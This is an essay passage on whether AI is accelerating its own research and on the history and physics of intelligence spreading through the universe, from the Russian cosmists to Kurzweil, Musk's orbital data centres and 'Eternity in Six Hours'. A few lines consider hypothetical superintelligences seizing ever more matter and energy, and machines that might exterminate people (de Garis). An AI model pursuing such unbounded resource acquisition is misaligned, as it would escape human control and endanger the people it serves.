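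Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company crosses it when AI abilities improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said that it might reach this point imminently. Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

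An intelligence explosion depends on whether the speedup compounds, and one doubling of speed can't show that. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that started in 2024, points out that the pace of progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in 2024, as measured by an index of many tests. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that, and the usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Each company had one jump, with roughly steady progress before and after it, whereas a feedback loop should make progress keep accelerating. The second jump may simply be Anthropic adopting the same methods later.

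Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates the general speed-up to around the time reasoning models appeared. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. It came from a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is also becoming harder to measure.

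In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who helped estimate how large a software explosion might be, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep speeding up. Readers of the report tended to treat these as one conclusion. Research at Anthropic has become about twice as fast without running short of computing power, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic economic models. A shortage could still appear later, and he thinks an explosion is far from inevitable. His view agrees with the estimate by Cunningham and his colleagues that the loop of 2026 was strong, but not yet strong enough to speed itself up.

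Axios notes that people also still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centres. This rules out full recursive self-improvement for now, but it doesn't show how much their work matters. If a researcher approves nearly everything an AI system proposes, little would change if the researcher stopped reviewing its proposals.

### Outside the laboratories

AI is most useful at work in programming, so a wider acceleration should appear there first. In a 2026 study, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not keep pace. After somebody writes the code, other people have to review it, test it and decide whether anyone needs the product. The number of releases is a crude measure, because a small repair counts as much as a major new program.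 Still, the study makes it risky to infer that when an AI company produces much more code, its useful results grow by a similar amount.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a broader argument of this kind in a November 2026 essay, "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it does best, and on open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor were already known for calling AI a "normal technology". They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this did not mean AI was mundane or predictable.

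Their argument has little force against an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because a company could automate its own research while hospitals, courts and most other firms carried on as before. It is a much stronger objection to Clark, who expects science as a whole to speed up within years. The change has already started in a few fields, above all mathematics and programming. In other sciences, his evidence is mostly early examples, such as viruses that researchers designed with AI and laboratory equipment that AI systems can operate remotely.

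## Where does the hope of an intelligent universe come from?

The belief that intelligence will fill the universe is older than the idea of the singularity. Russian writers held it before anyone had built an electronic computer, for reasons unrelated to self-improving machines. The belief usually combines three claims: that intelligence can spread through the universe, that it will, and that this is the universe's purpose. Several of the writers who shaped the idea, however, accepted one of these claims and rejected another.

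### The Russian cosmists

Cosmism is the view that humanity's task is to spread mind through the cosmos. The art journal e-flux names its founder as Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903 and whose followers published his writings as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The task was to bring the dead back to life, and Fedorov, though a devout Christian, didn't think people should wait for God to do it. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, he wanted science to revive everyone's ancestors, make people immortal and finally bring the cosmos under human control. He expected scientists to collect the scattered particles of each body and put them back together. Earth could not hold all the generations that had ever lived, so they would need other planets.

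In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, worked out the basic mathematics of space travel by rocket. According to *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (Siddiqi, 2016), he might have met Fedorov as a teenager. He later echoed Fedorov on why people should move into space, but his main reason was his own belief that every atom can feel.

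*Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (Hagemeister, 2021) explains the theory that an atom in a stone is in a dreamless sleep. The atom feels happiness and sorrow in an animal, and becomes conscious in a highly developed brain. When the animal dies, the atom survives and eventually becomes part of something else. Its future therefore depends on what kinds of bodies exist for it to enter. If the universe contained only perfect and happy beings, every atom would be happy whenever it was awake.

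This gave Tsiolkovsky a reason to kill as well as to settle the whole universe. He wanted a perfected human race to remove all imperfect life, including every animal, most plants and the people he considered defective, as a gardener pulls up weeds. He also believed that a benevolent cause had created the universe and that its will acted through human beings, so he accepted all three claims. In the last stage he foresaw, humans would give up their bodies and become a kind of radiation. We know of this stage from the scientist Alexander Chizhevsky's account of their conversations, first published in 1977.

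Few people outside Russia could have read any of this at the time. Tsiolkovsky published his philosophy himself, in small booklets that soon became rare. *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* traces the idea that he and Fedorov belonged to one school to participants in a series of memorial conferences in the late 1960s. Hagemeister remarks that similar ideas are "resurfacing" in the books of Hans Moravec and the American physicist Frank Tipler, but gives no evidence that either man had read Tsiolkovsky.

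### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest who studied fossils, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s. The Church would not let him publish it, so it came out only after his death in 1955. He argued that matter tends to become more complex, and that consciousness increases with complexity. Atoms formed molecules, molecules formed cells, and cells formed animals with brains. Human thought then spread around the planet in a layer that he called the noosphere, by analogy with the biosphere.

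Because the Earth is a sphere with limited room, people press closer together as they multiply and communicate. Teilhard expected this pressure to unite their minds at what he called the Omega Point, with each person becoming more fully an individual in the process. For Teilhard, Omega was also God, who already existed and had been drawing evolution towards himself from the start.

The one documented link between Teilhard and the Russian cosmists is the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, whom historians now count among the cosmists. He lectured in Paris in the 1920s and later adopted the word "noosphere", which he credited to the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who had worked the idea out with Teilhard.

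Teilhard often comes up in discussions of an intelligent universe. He believed that the universe has a purpose and that this purpose is mind, but he expected thought to concentrate on one planet and finally leave matter behind, rather than spread through space.

### Bernal's route to the stars

J. D. Bernal, a British Marxist who became famous for his work on crystals, held nearly the opposite view. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he described how people might colonise most of the stars, and he did so without appealing to any cosmic purpose.

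Bernal's argument starts with energy. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's output, so people who lived in space could use far more. They would build hollow globes about ten miles across, mostly out of asteroids, each with perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 inhabitants. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and raw material. This pressure, or the knowledge that the sun was failing, would eventually drive some adventurous colony to travel to another star, which would take hundreds or thousands of years. Bernal thought it unlikely that people used to living in space would stop there. They would go on to turn the stars into efficient heat engines, because a star left alone wastes its energy. He gave no dates, but he thought good management could make the life of the universe millions of millions of times longer.

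Bernal expected the travellers to change too. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, which he compared to the life of a larva, an operation would move a person's brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and new sense organs. Brains could then link up by radio into groups that would be practically immortal, since new members could replace old ones without a break in the group's memories. Such beings would need little air or food, so space would suit them better than it suits people with bodies. Bernal wondered whether they would all merge into a single intelligence, but thought the distances made it more likely that many separate ones would develop.

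Bernal suggested that in the very long run humanity might consist of atoms in space that communicate by radiation, and might finally turn into light. This closely resembles Tsiolkovsky's radiant humanity, but Bernal can't have taken it from Chizhevsky's account, which appeared six years after Bernal died. In *The Man of the Future* (Taranaki Daily News, 1929), a reviewer asked whether people wanted this more than "the old heaven and the old earth".

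Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". When he asked what the human race was for, he set aside "the glory of God", since that answer applied equally to everything else in creation, and looked to history and economics instead. He thought people had developed intelligence to get food and comfort, and that once they had plenty of both, some might begin to live in order to think. He expected these to be mainly scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population. Everyone else could stay on Earth, possibly in a human zoo so well run that they never noticed they were in one.

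### A universe that wakes too late

Olaf Stapledon, an English philosopher and novelist, treated the hope of a cosmic mind as a tragedy. The MIT Press Reader's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* traces his vision to a night in September 1915, when he was serving with an ambulance unit on the Western Front and lay outdoors trying to see the stars as they really are.

His novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows humanity through two billion years and many species. In the chapter *The Last of Man*, the final species, which lives on Neptune, hopes that humanity is the seed of a "world-soul" that will wake for a while before the universe runs down. Then a disease of the stars reaches the sun. The last people design microscopic seeds of life for the sunlight to carry across the galaxy, each with a tendency to evolve towards intelligence. They have little hope that any will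 survive, and by the end they are too ill to do the work properly.

In Stapledon's later novel, *Star Maker* (1937), a cosmic mind does wake. Civilisations surround their suns with rings of artificial planets and join their minds by telepathy, first on single worlds, then across galaxies. But when they try to move stars and draw more power from them, the stars turn out to be alive and destroy the planets around them. By the time slightly more than half the galaxies have joined the cosmic mind, the stars have burnt out and the remaining populations live inside the shells of the dead stars. The mind is complete only for a moment, and then meets the maker of the universe, who has made many other universes and does not particularly love this one.

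In his preface, Stapledon acknowledged that some of his ideas about artificial planets came from Bernal's book. His novel also describes "light traps" that surround every solar system and dim the whole galaxy. The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon’s Cosmology of Peace* notes that the physicist Freeman Dyson credited the novel with the idea now called a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star. Most other lines of influence are harder to trace than these. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* says that science fiction writers reused Bernal's ideas for decades, some without knowing his book.

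### Asimov's computer and Tipler's collapse

Isaac Asimov replaced telepathy with computers in his short story "The Last Question" (1956). In 2061, two drunken technicians ask a giant computer whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual loss of usable energy. It answers that it has insufficient data. People become immortal, their numbers double every ten years, and they fill one galaxy after another. From time to time someone asks the question again and gets the same answer. Eventually human minds merge with the last computer, which keeps thinking after the stars have died and time has ended. When it finds the answer, it says "Let there be light", and there is light.

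Asimov's story, in which each of the later computers designs its own successor, appeared two years before Good described the same loop in his lecture at IBM. But each generation of computer takes a million years or more, so there is no intelligence explosion. People also spread across the universe in the story, but population growth drives them rather than the computers' self-improvement.

Tipler tried to give the idea of a cosmic mind a basis in physics. In 1986 he and the British cosmologist John Barrow proposed a "final anthropic principle", which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner suggested calling it the completely ridiculous anthropic principle. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler proposed his own mechanism for how intelligence could last forever in a universe that ends, though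 he borrowed the name Omega Point from Teilhard.

This hope depends on the universe ceasing to expand and collapsing. Before that happens, self-reproducing probes must carry intelligence everywhere, so that it can make the collapse faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences that could power machines, much as the difference between a hot boiler and a cold condenser powers a steam engine. As the end approached, the available energy and the speed of the machines would both grow without limit.

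An infinite number of thoughts could fit into a finite time if the speed of computing were inversely proportional to the time left. The machines would then do as many calculations between one hour and half an hour before the end as between half an hour and a quarter of an hour. The remaining time can halve infinitely often, so the total would be infinite, and the minds inside would never experience a last moment. Tipler thought they would use this power to simulate everyone who had ever lived. This would achieve the resurrection Fedorov wanted by another method, although here too the similarity doesn't show that Fedorov influenced Tipler.

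In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if the expansion of the universe were slowing down. The expansion is speeding up. Nobody knows exactly why, so a collapse in the distant future cannot be ruled out, but the evidence suggests that the universe will keep expanding. If it does, Tipler's machines would have no collapse to draw their energy from.

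He replied that intelligent life would cancel the acceleration by destroying ordinary matter on an enormous scale. In his view, the laws of physics require a final collapse, so life must survive and bring it about. The theory originally described how life could use a collapse, but it now required life to cause one. Few physicists have accepted the argument that this must happen.

### Where the two ideas met

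Moravec linked the hope of an intelligent universe to self-improving machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to take over their own design and improve themselves faster and faster. Since they would not need air, food or a planet, most would work in space, where there is far more energy and material. He imagined a civilisation that spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind", and might eventually turn the entire universe into one thinking thing. Like Bernal, he thought that minds without bodies were better suited to space, but his machines did not need a human brain inside. Tipler later used Moravec's estimates of how much computing a human mind requires.

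In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2002) complained that cosmologists treat intelligence as a bit of froth with no effect on the fate of the universe. He thought intelligence would eventually "trump cosmology". As an early example, he said that asteroids have changed the course of life on Earth several times, but that people would soon be able to destroy them before they hit.

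He thought intelligence could grow inward, by computing with smaller and smaller pieces of matter, or outward, by using more matter. So far most growth has been inward, because engineers have kept shrinking transistors. Once machines compute with single molecules, further shrinking becomes very difficult, and growth has to turn outward. This outward growth connects his singularity to his cosmology. He expected intelligence to have used nearly all the available matter and energy in the solar system by some time in the 22nd century, and then to spread beyond it.

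If nothing can travel faster than light, intelligence will take a very long time to fill the rest of the universe. Kurzweil thought it could do so within 300 years if there are shortcuts, such as wormholes, though he stressed that these were a conjecture. The 300-year figure comes from assuming that computing capacity grows a thousandfold every decade. Over thirty decades, capacity would grow by a factor of 10⁹⁰, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. The calculation compares how fast computers work with how much the universe can store, and it also assumes that someone can reach all the matter. In 300 years, light travels only 300 light years, a small fraction of the width of our galaxy.

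### The six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil placed this forecast at the end of a history of the universe in six epochs. Each epoch has a new way of storing and processing information, and produces the tools for the next:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** After the Big Bang, atoms form and combine into molecules. The information lies in their structure.
2. **Biology.** Some molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of which designs have worked.
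3. **Brains.** Evolution produces animals that store information in patterns of nerve cells and can learn within a single lifetime.
4. **Technology.** One species with a large brain and useful hands makes tools, then machines that process information themselves.
5. **The merger of technology and human intelligence.** People combine what their brains can do with the speed, memory and easy copying of computers. This epoch begins with the singularity.
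6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy everywhere to support thought.

In the talk, Kurzweil said the steps get shorter because each one uses the tools created by the one before. This idea is the core of his law of accelerating returns. DNA took billions of years to appear, the main body plans of animals took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands.

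The first four epochs are a reasonable, if selective, summary of what has happened, but they give little reason to expect the sixth. In every earlier case, the new process took hold in one small place and left almost everything else as it was. Most living things still have no brain, and nearly all the matter in the solar system is still in the first epoch. The sixth epoch would be the first to take over everything, a difference that is easy to miss in the list.

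Kurzweil also argued from astronomers' failure to find other civilisations. If technological civilisations were common, many would be millions or billions of years ahead of us. He thought a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from simple machines to filling its part of the cosmos with intelligence, so we should see the results. Because we see none, he concluded that humanity is probably in the lead, and in the book he described filling the universe with intelligence as our destiny. But he reached this conclusion by assuming that advanced civilisations spread. The lack of evidence fits equally well with civilisations that never spread or that die out, so it can't be evidence that ours will spread.

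Kurzweil doesn't mention Fedorov, Teilhard, Bernal or Stapledon in the talk. He knew Moravec's work well and drew on it in his books. The phrase "the universe wakes up" sounds like Stapledon, but in Stapledon's novel the waking happens after the stars have died and is of no use to anyone afterwards.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis turned the cosmic hope into a political cause. He predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects", artificial minds trillions of times more capable than ours, and "Terrans", who oppose it. The Cosmists regard building such minds as humanity's destiny, even if the machines later exterminate people, while the Terrans would go to war to prevent it. De Garis expected billions of deaths and, though the prospect horrified him, leaned towards the Cosmists. He derived their name from "cosmos", whereas the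 American AI researcher Ben Goertzel acknowledged the Russian cosmists in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010).

### What a singularity would imply

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the awakening "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". The phrase combines all three claims, but none of them follows from a singularity.

Whether intelligence can spread depends on distances, energy and the speed of light, which a singularity would not change. Much more capable engineers might solve problems that we can't, but only if physics allows a solution. Spreading also doesn't require a singularity, since Bernal's plan didn't involve one.

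The claim that intelligence will spread also requires a motive. Kurzweil said that wanting "ever-greater horizons" is in the nature of intelligence, but he gave no further reason, and at the end of the talk he allowed that our descendants could decide whether to keep expanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a better argument. More matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligence would probably want them whatever its goals. One expanding group would also be enough to start the process, even if everyone else stayed home.

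Both points make expansion more likely, but a goal can be modest, and if only one group wanted to leave, the others might stop it. Distance may also matter more to a fast mind than to a slow one. A message to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years, which would feel like eight and a half million years to a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. The futurist John Smart proposed in 2012 that, for reasons like this, advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser computers and leave the rest of the universe alone.

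Even if intelligence filled the universe, that would not establish that this was the universe's purpose, just as mould covering a loaf of bread does not show that the loaf was baked for the mould. Teilhard and Tsiolkovsky each believed that a being or a cause wanted the universe to develop in a certain direction, and a reader who doesn't share that belief has no reason to accept their conclusion. Kurzweil opened his talk by claiming that the universe is very precisely arranged, in a way that allowed people to evolve and discuss it. If the laws of physics had been slightly different, there might have been no life. That would show at most that the universe permits intelligence, not that it exists for the sake of intelligence, and still less that we have a duty to fill it.

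## Could intelligence spread through the universe?

The known laws of physics would allow intelligence to leave Earth and settle a great many galaxies, within limits set by energy, heat and the speed of light. It is harder to say whether engineers could ever do it, because the largest schemes depend on machines that nobody has built. These machines would have to mine their own raw materials, copy themselves and keep working for thousands or even billions of years.

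### Collecting a star's light

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and nearly all of it escapes into space. In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation would eventually collect most of its star's light. A Dyson swarm would do this with separate collectors, each in its own orbit. Unlike a swarm, a solid shell would be crushed by the star's gravity, and nothing would hold it in place if it drifted off centre.

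A swarm needs surprisingly little material. Collectors completely surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would have a total area of about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would provide almost four kilograms per square metre, as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

The swarm would have to radiate away the energy it collects, because computers turn nearly all the power they use into heat, and radiation is the only way to lose heat in space. A star inside a complete swarm would look dim in visible light but bright in infrared, so astronomers on other worlds could find it.

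### How much computing the energy buys

Seth Lloyd also worked out how good a computer could possibly be. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considered a machine with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least a certain time to change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc². The limit is therefore 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise it, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd estimated the machine's memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

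To reach these limits, the machine would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, a one-kilogram machine would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to do this, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

Lloyd's lower estimate, for ordinary matter, is that a kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit. That is 10²⁴ times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, but nobody has a design for such a machine either.

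Energy is a tighter limit than matter. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature and is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The brain runs on 20 watts, which would be enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Each calculation may erase many bits, but it still seems possible for machines to be much more efficient than a brain. In principle, computers can also avoid releasing much of this heat by erasing very few bits.

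A swarm would have trouble working as a single mind, and would probably be more like a civilisation whose members write to each other. Light takes more than six minutes to cross a swarm the size of Mercury's orbit, which would feel like about 12 years to a mind a million times faster than ours. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

### A millionth of the Sun

In June 2026 Elon Musk claimed that AI running on a millionth of the Sun's power could have more than a million times the intelligence of all humanity (Business Today, *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'*, 2026). A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 2.4 billion times the 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts that eight billion human brains use at 20 watts each. Musk's claim would therefore hold if the machines were at least 1/2,400 as energy-efficient as brains and if intelligence increased in proportion to power.

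Existing chips may already meet the first condition. According to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026), a reference design for a 100-megawatt data centre from the chipmaker Nvidia performs about 2 × 10²¹ low-precision calculations per second. That is 2 × 10¹³ per watt. On Kurzweil's estimate, a brain performs 5 × 10¹⁴ per watt, so the chips are about 1/25 as efficient. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁸ calculations per second, the chips are only 1/2,500 as efficient and narrowly fail the condition.

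The second condition is much more doubtful, for the same reason that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. If the machines were only as capable as people, a million times humanity's brainpower would let them do an enormous amount of work, but not necessarily produce any thought beyond human ability.

By December Musk was using larger numbers. Sina Finance's *埃隆·马斯克：利用太阳能量的一小部分驱动的人工智能，其智能水* (2026) reports him saying that efficiently converting solar energy into computing would yield at least a quadrillion times human intelligence. This figure comes from the same division of the Sun's power by the power human brains use. The Sun's whole output is 2.4 quadrillion times what human brains use, so the claim now requires nearly all the sunlight and machines almost half as efficient as brains.

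### One million satellites

Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and ended with "expansion to the Universe". The first step is to put data centres in orbit, where the sunlight is nearly constant. He expected that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI.

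SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reports that if SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton supporting 100 kilowatts of computing, it would add 100 gigawatts a year. Rockets carried only about 3,000 tons into orbit in 2025. Musk saw a way to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year from Earth. Factories on the Moon, with an electromagnetic launcher, could then add 500,000 to 1,000,000 gigawatts a year.

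On 30 January, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million of them. It called the system a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) traces this phrase to a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by their energy use. A type II civilisation uses all the energy its star puts out.

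The FCC approved the plan, now named Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX aims to launch the first satellites in 2027, according to Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026). As of early December, it has launched none. The American Astronomical Society objected that so many satellites would damage astronomy, but the FCC ruled that this was outside its jurisdiction.

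Each satellite is meant to supply 175 kilowatts of computing power on average, though the first design supplies about 120. Szondy (2026) puts their size at 70 to 75 metres in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would provide 175 gigawatts, about as much as all the human brains on Earth use. Heffernan calculates that this is about three times what the world's data centres used in 2025.

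SpaceX may never build anything like that many. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX said in its own filing that adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually. US authorities have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year, and the rocket has reached orbit just twice. In four independent cost models, computing in orbit costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures do not depend on his opinion.

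Heat is another difficulty because space, though cold, has no air or water to carry it away. A satellite that uses 175 kilowatts needs about 190 square metres of radiator panels at room temperature, even if both sides face dark sky. Musk has dismissed the problem, pointing out that SpaceX already cools about 10,000 satellites. Those satellites use far less power, but radiators of the necessary size are physically possible.

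Even the complete constellation would be a tiny step towards a Dyson swarm, using less than one two-billionth of the power in Musk's June claim. At 100 gigawatts a year, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years. From the Moon, at Musk's highest rate, it would take 380,000 years, assuming no satellite ever wore out. At a fixed rate of production, a swarm would take far too long, so the factories would have to build more factories.

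### From Mercury to other galaxies

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relied on such factories in their 2013 paper "Eternity in Six Hours". They asked whether a civilisation could start settling the entire reachable universe from one solar system, using only technology that known physics allows.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar collectors and a robotic factory on Mercury. The factory mines the planet and turns the rock into more collectors, which power more mining. They assumed that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight they receive, that a tenth of the resulting energy does useful work, and that half of Mercury's mass is usable. They also allowed five years for turning rock into a working collector. On these assumptions, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of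 it in the last four.

Energy hardly limits the pace. In one year, a square kilometre of collectors near Mercury would supply enough useful energy to lift the material for more than a hundred others. The five-year delay matters much more, but even if it were 50 years, the job would take about two centuries, still very short compared with the journeys that follow. The plan fails only if the factories can't reproduce without human help.

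The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries fuel only for slowing down when it arrives. It then builds copies of itself, which spread through the new galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg considered three speeds, each with its own fuel for stopping: nuclear fission for 50 percent of the speed of light, fusion for 80 percent and antimatter for 99 percent. Even the slowest of these probes would travel almost 9,000 times as fast as the Voyager 1 spacecraft, which moves at about 17 kilometres per second.

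The galaxy counts in this table are theirs. The last column is a simple calculation of how long the Sun takes to give off enough energy to launch one 500-tonne craft towards each galaxy, ignoring losses in the launcher.

| Probe speed | Galaxies within reach | Present distance of the farthest | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | About 4 billion light years | 35 minutes |
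| 80% of light speed | 762 million | About 8 billion light years | 17 hours |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | About 13 billion light years | 34 days |

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that launching the craft would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output, hence the title of their paper, "Eternity in Six Hours". The figure depends on how heavy the craft are, how many spares go with each one and how much energy the launcher wastes. But energy is not the main obstacle under any plausible assumptions, because the Sun will shine for billions of years.

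Stopping is much harder than starting. The mass a rocket needs for each kilogram it brings to a halt is

((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u)

where v is its speed, c is the speed of light and u is the speed of its exhaust. Fission can produce an exhaust speed of perhaps 4 percent of light speed. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would then need about 900 tonnes at launch for each kilogram it delivered, so a 500-tonne craft could deliver only about half a kilogram. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore looked at very small payloads, down to 30 grams. Whether 30 grams of machinery could rebuild an industrial civilisation from the rock it lands on is probably the most doubtful part of their scheme.

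The expansion of space helps probes on the longest journeys by gradually slowing them relative to the galaxies around them. By the time the distances between galaxies have doubled, a probe that left at 50 percent of light speed has slowed to about 28 percent. It then needs only about 1.2 tonnes for each kilogram it delivers. But the doubling takes more than ten billion years, and the probe must still work at the end. It also has to avoid dust. At 99 percent of light speed, hitting a one-gram grain would release as much energy as a 130-kiloton bomb. Space between galaxies is very empty, so Armstrong and Sandberg proposed sending several probes to each target, and far more at the highest speed.

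### The reachable universe

The reachable universe is the part of the universe that a probe leaving now could ever reach. It is limited because the expansion of space is speeding up. The probe is like an ant walking along a rubber band while someone stretches it. If the stretching stays steady or slows down, the ant eventually reaches the far end. If the stretching keeps speeding up, the rubber ahead can lengthen faster than the ant covers it, and the ant can never reach any point beyond a certain distance.

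Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could reach only places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers can see objects that are now as far as 46 billion light years away, because the light left when they were much closer. Only about 5 percent of the volume of the observable universe is therefore still reachable, so "filling the universe with intelligence" could mean at most filling that part.

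The reachable region also shrinks by one light year in radius, measured in today's distances, for every year of delay. Each year this removes about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume, or between one and four galaxies, depending on how small a galaxy one counts. A thousand years of preparation would put less than a millionth of the region out of reach. After something like 150 billion years, only the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with our own will still be reachable.

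Settlers who travelled far enough could never report back. A light-speed probe can reach a galaxy 16 billion light years away, but a reply would have to cross space that has expanded in the meantime. Settlers could send news of their arrival home only from galaxies within about 8 billion light years, a region that makes up an eighth of the reachable volume. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) examines this problem. Any intelligence that spread so widely would end up as separate groups unable to influence each other, which rules out a single cosmic mind like Stapledon's.

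Intelligence probably couldn't last forever either. Dyson proposed in 1979 that life in an expanding universe could think infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy, by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for increasingly long periods. Astronomers had not yet discovered that the expansion is speeding up. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal material life is implausible in any universe and calls the expansion that Dyson found appealing "a chimera". The limits it describes are so far in the future that they would affect almost nobody's plans.

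### Can anything go faster than light?

Kurzweil's hope that intelligence might fill the universe within 300 years depends on getting round the speed of light. He mentioned wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels between distant places. Einstein's equations allow them, but in 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne showed that a wormhole would need matter with negative energy to hold it open for a traveller to pass through. Physicists have measured effects attributed to negative energy on a very small scale. Nobody knows how to collect enough of it for a wormhole, and quantum theory appears to limit how much can exist in one place and for how long. The "warp drive" that Miguel Alcubierre proposed in 1994 would also need negative energy.

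A wormhole would also need an opening at the far end. Somebody would have to carry that opening there in an ordinary spacecraft, slower than light, so a wormhole could not bring the first settlers to a distant galaxy within 300 Earth years. In relativity, any way to travel faster than light at will would also let people send messages into their own past. Many physicists take this as a sign that faster-than-light travel is impossible, though they have no proof.

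Quantum entanglement can't be used to send messages faster than light, even though measurements on two entangled particles agree instantly at any distance. Each observer sees random results and finds the agreement only after the two compare results through an ordinary channel.

The laws of physics allow travellers to experience a shorter trip. At 99 percent of light speed, a clock on board runs about seven times slower than one at home, so crossing the galaxy takes about 14,000 years on the ship instead of 100,000. A machine could also switch itself off on the way. Neither method shortens the wait for people at home.

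### If it is possible, why has nobody done it?

The strongest objection to this idea is that nobody has found any trace of probes from other civilisations, though there has been plenty of time for them to arrive. Our galaxy is more than 10 billion years old and about 100,000 light years across. Probes travelling at 1 percent of light speed could cross it in 10 million years, about a thousandth of its age. This problem is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" at lunch in 1950. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) lists Tsiolkovsky among those who also raised it.

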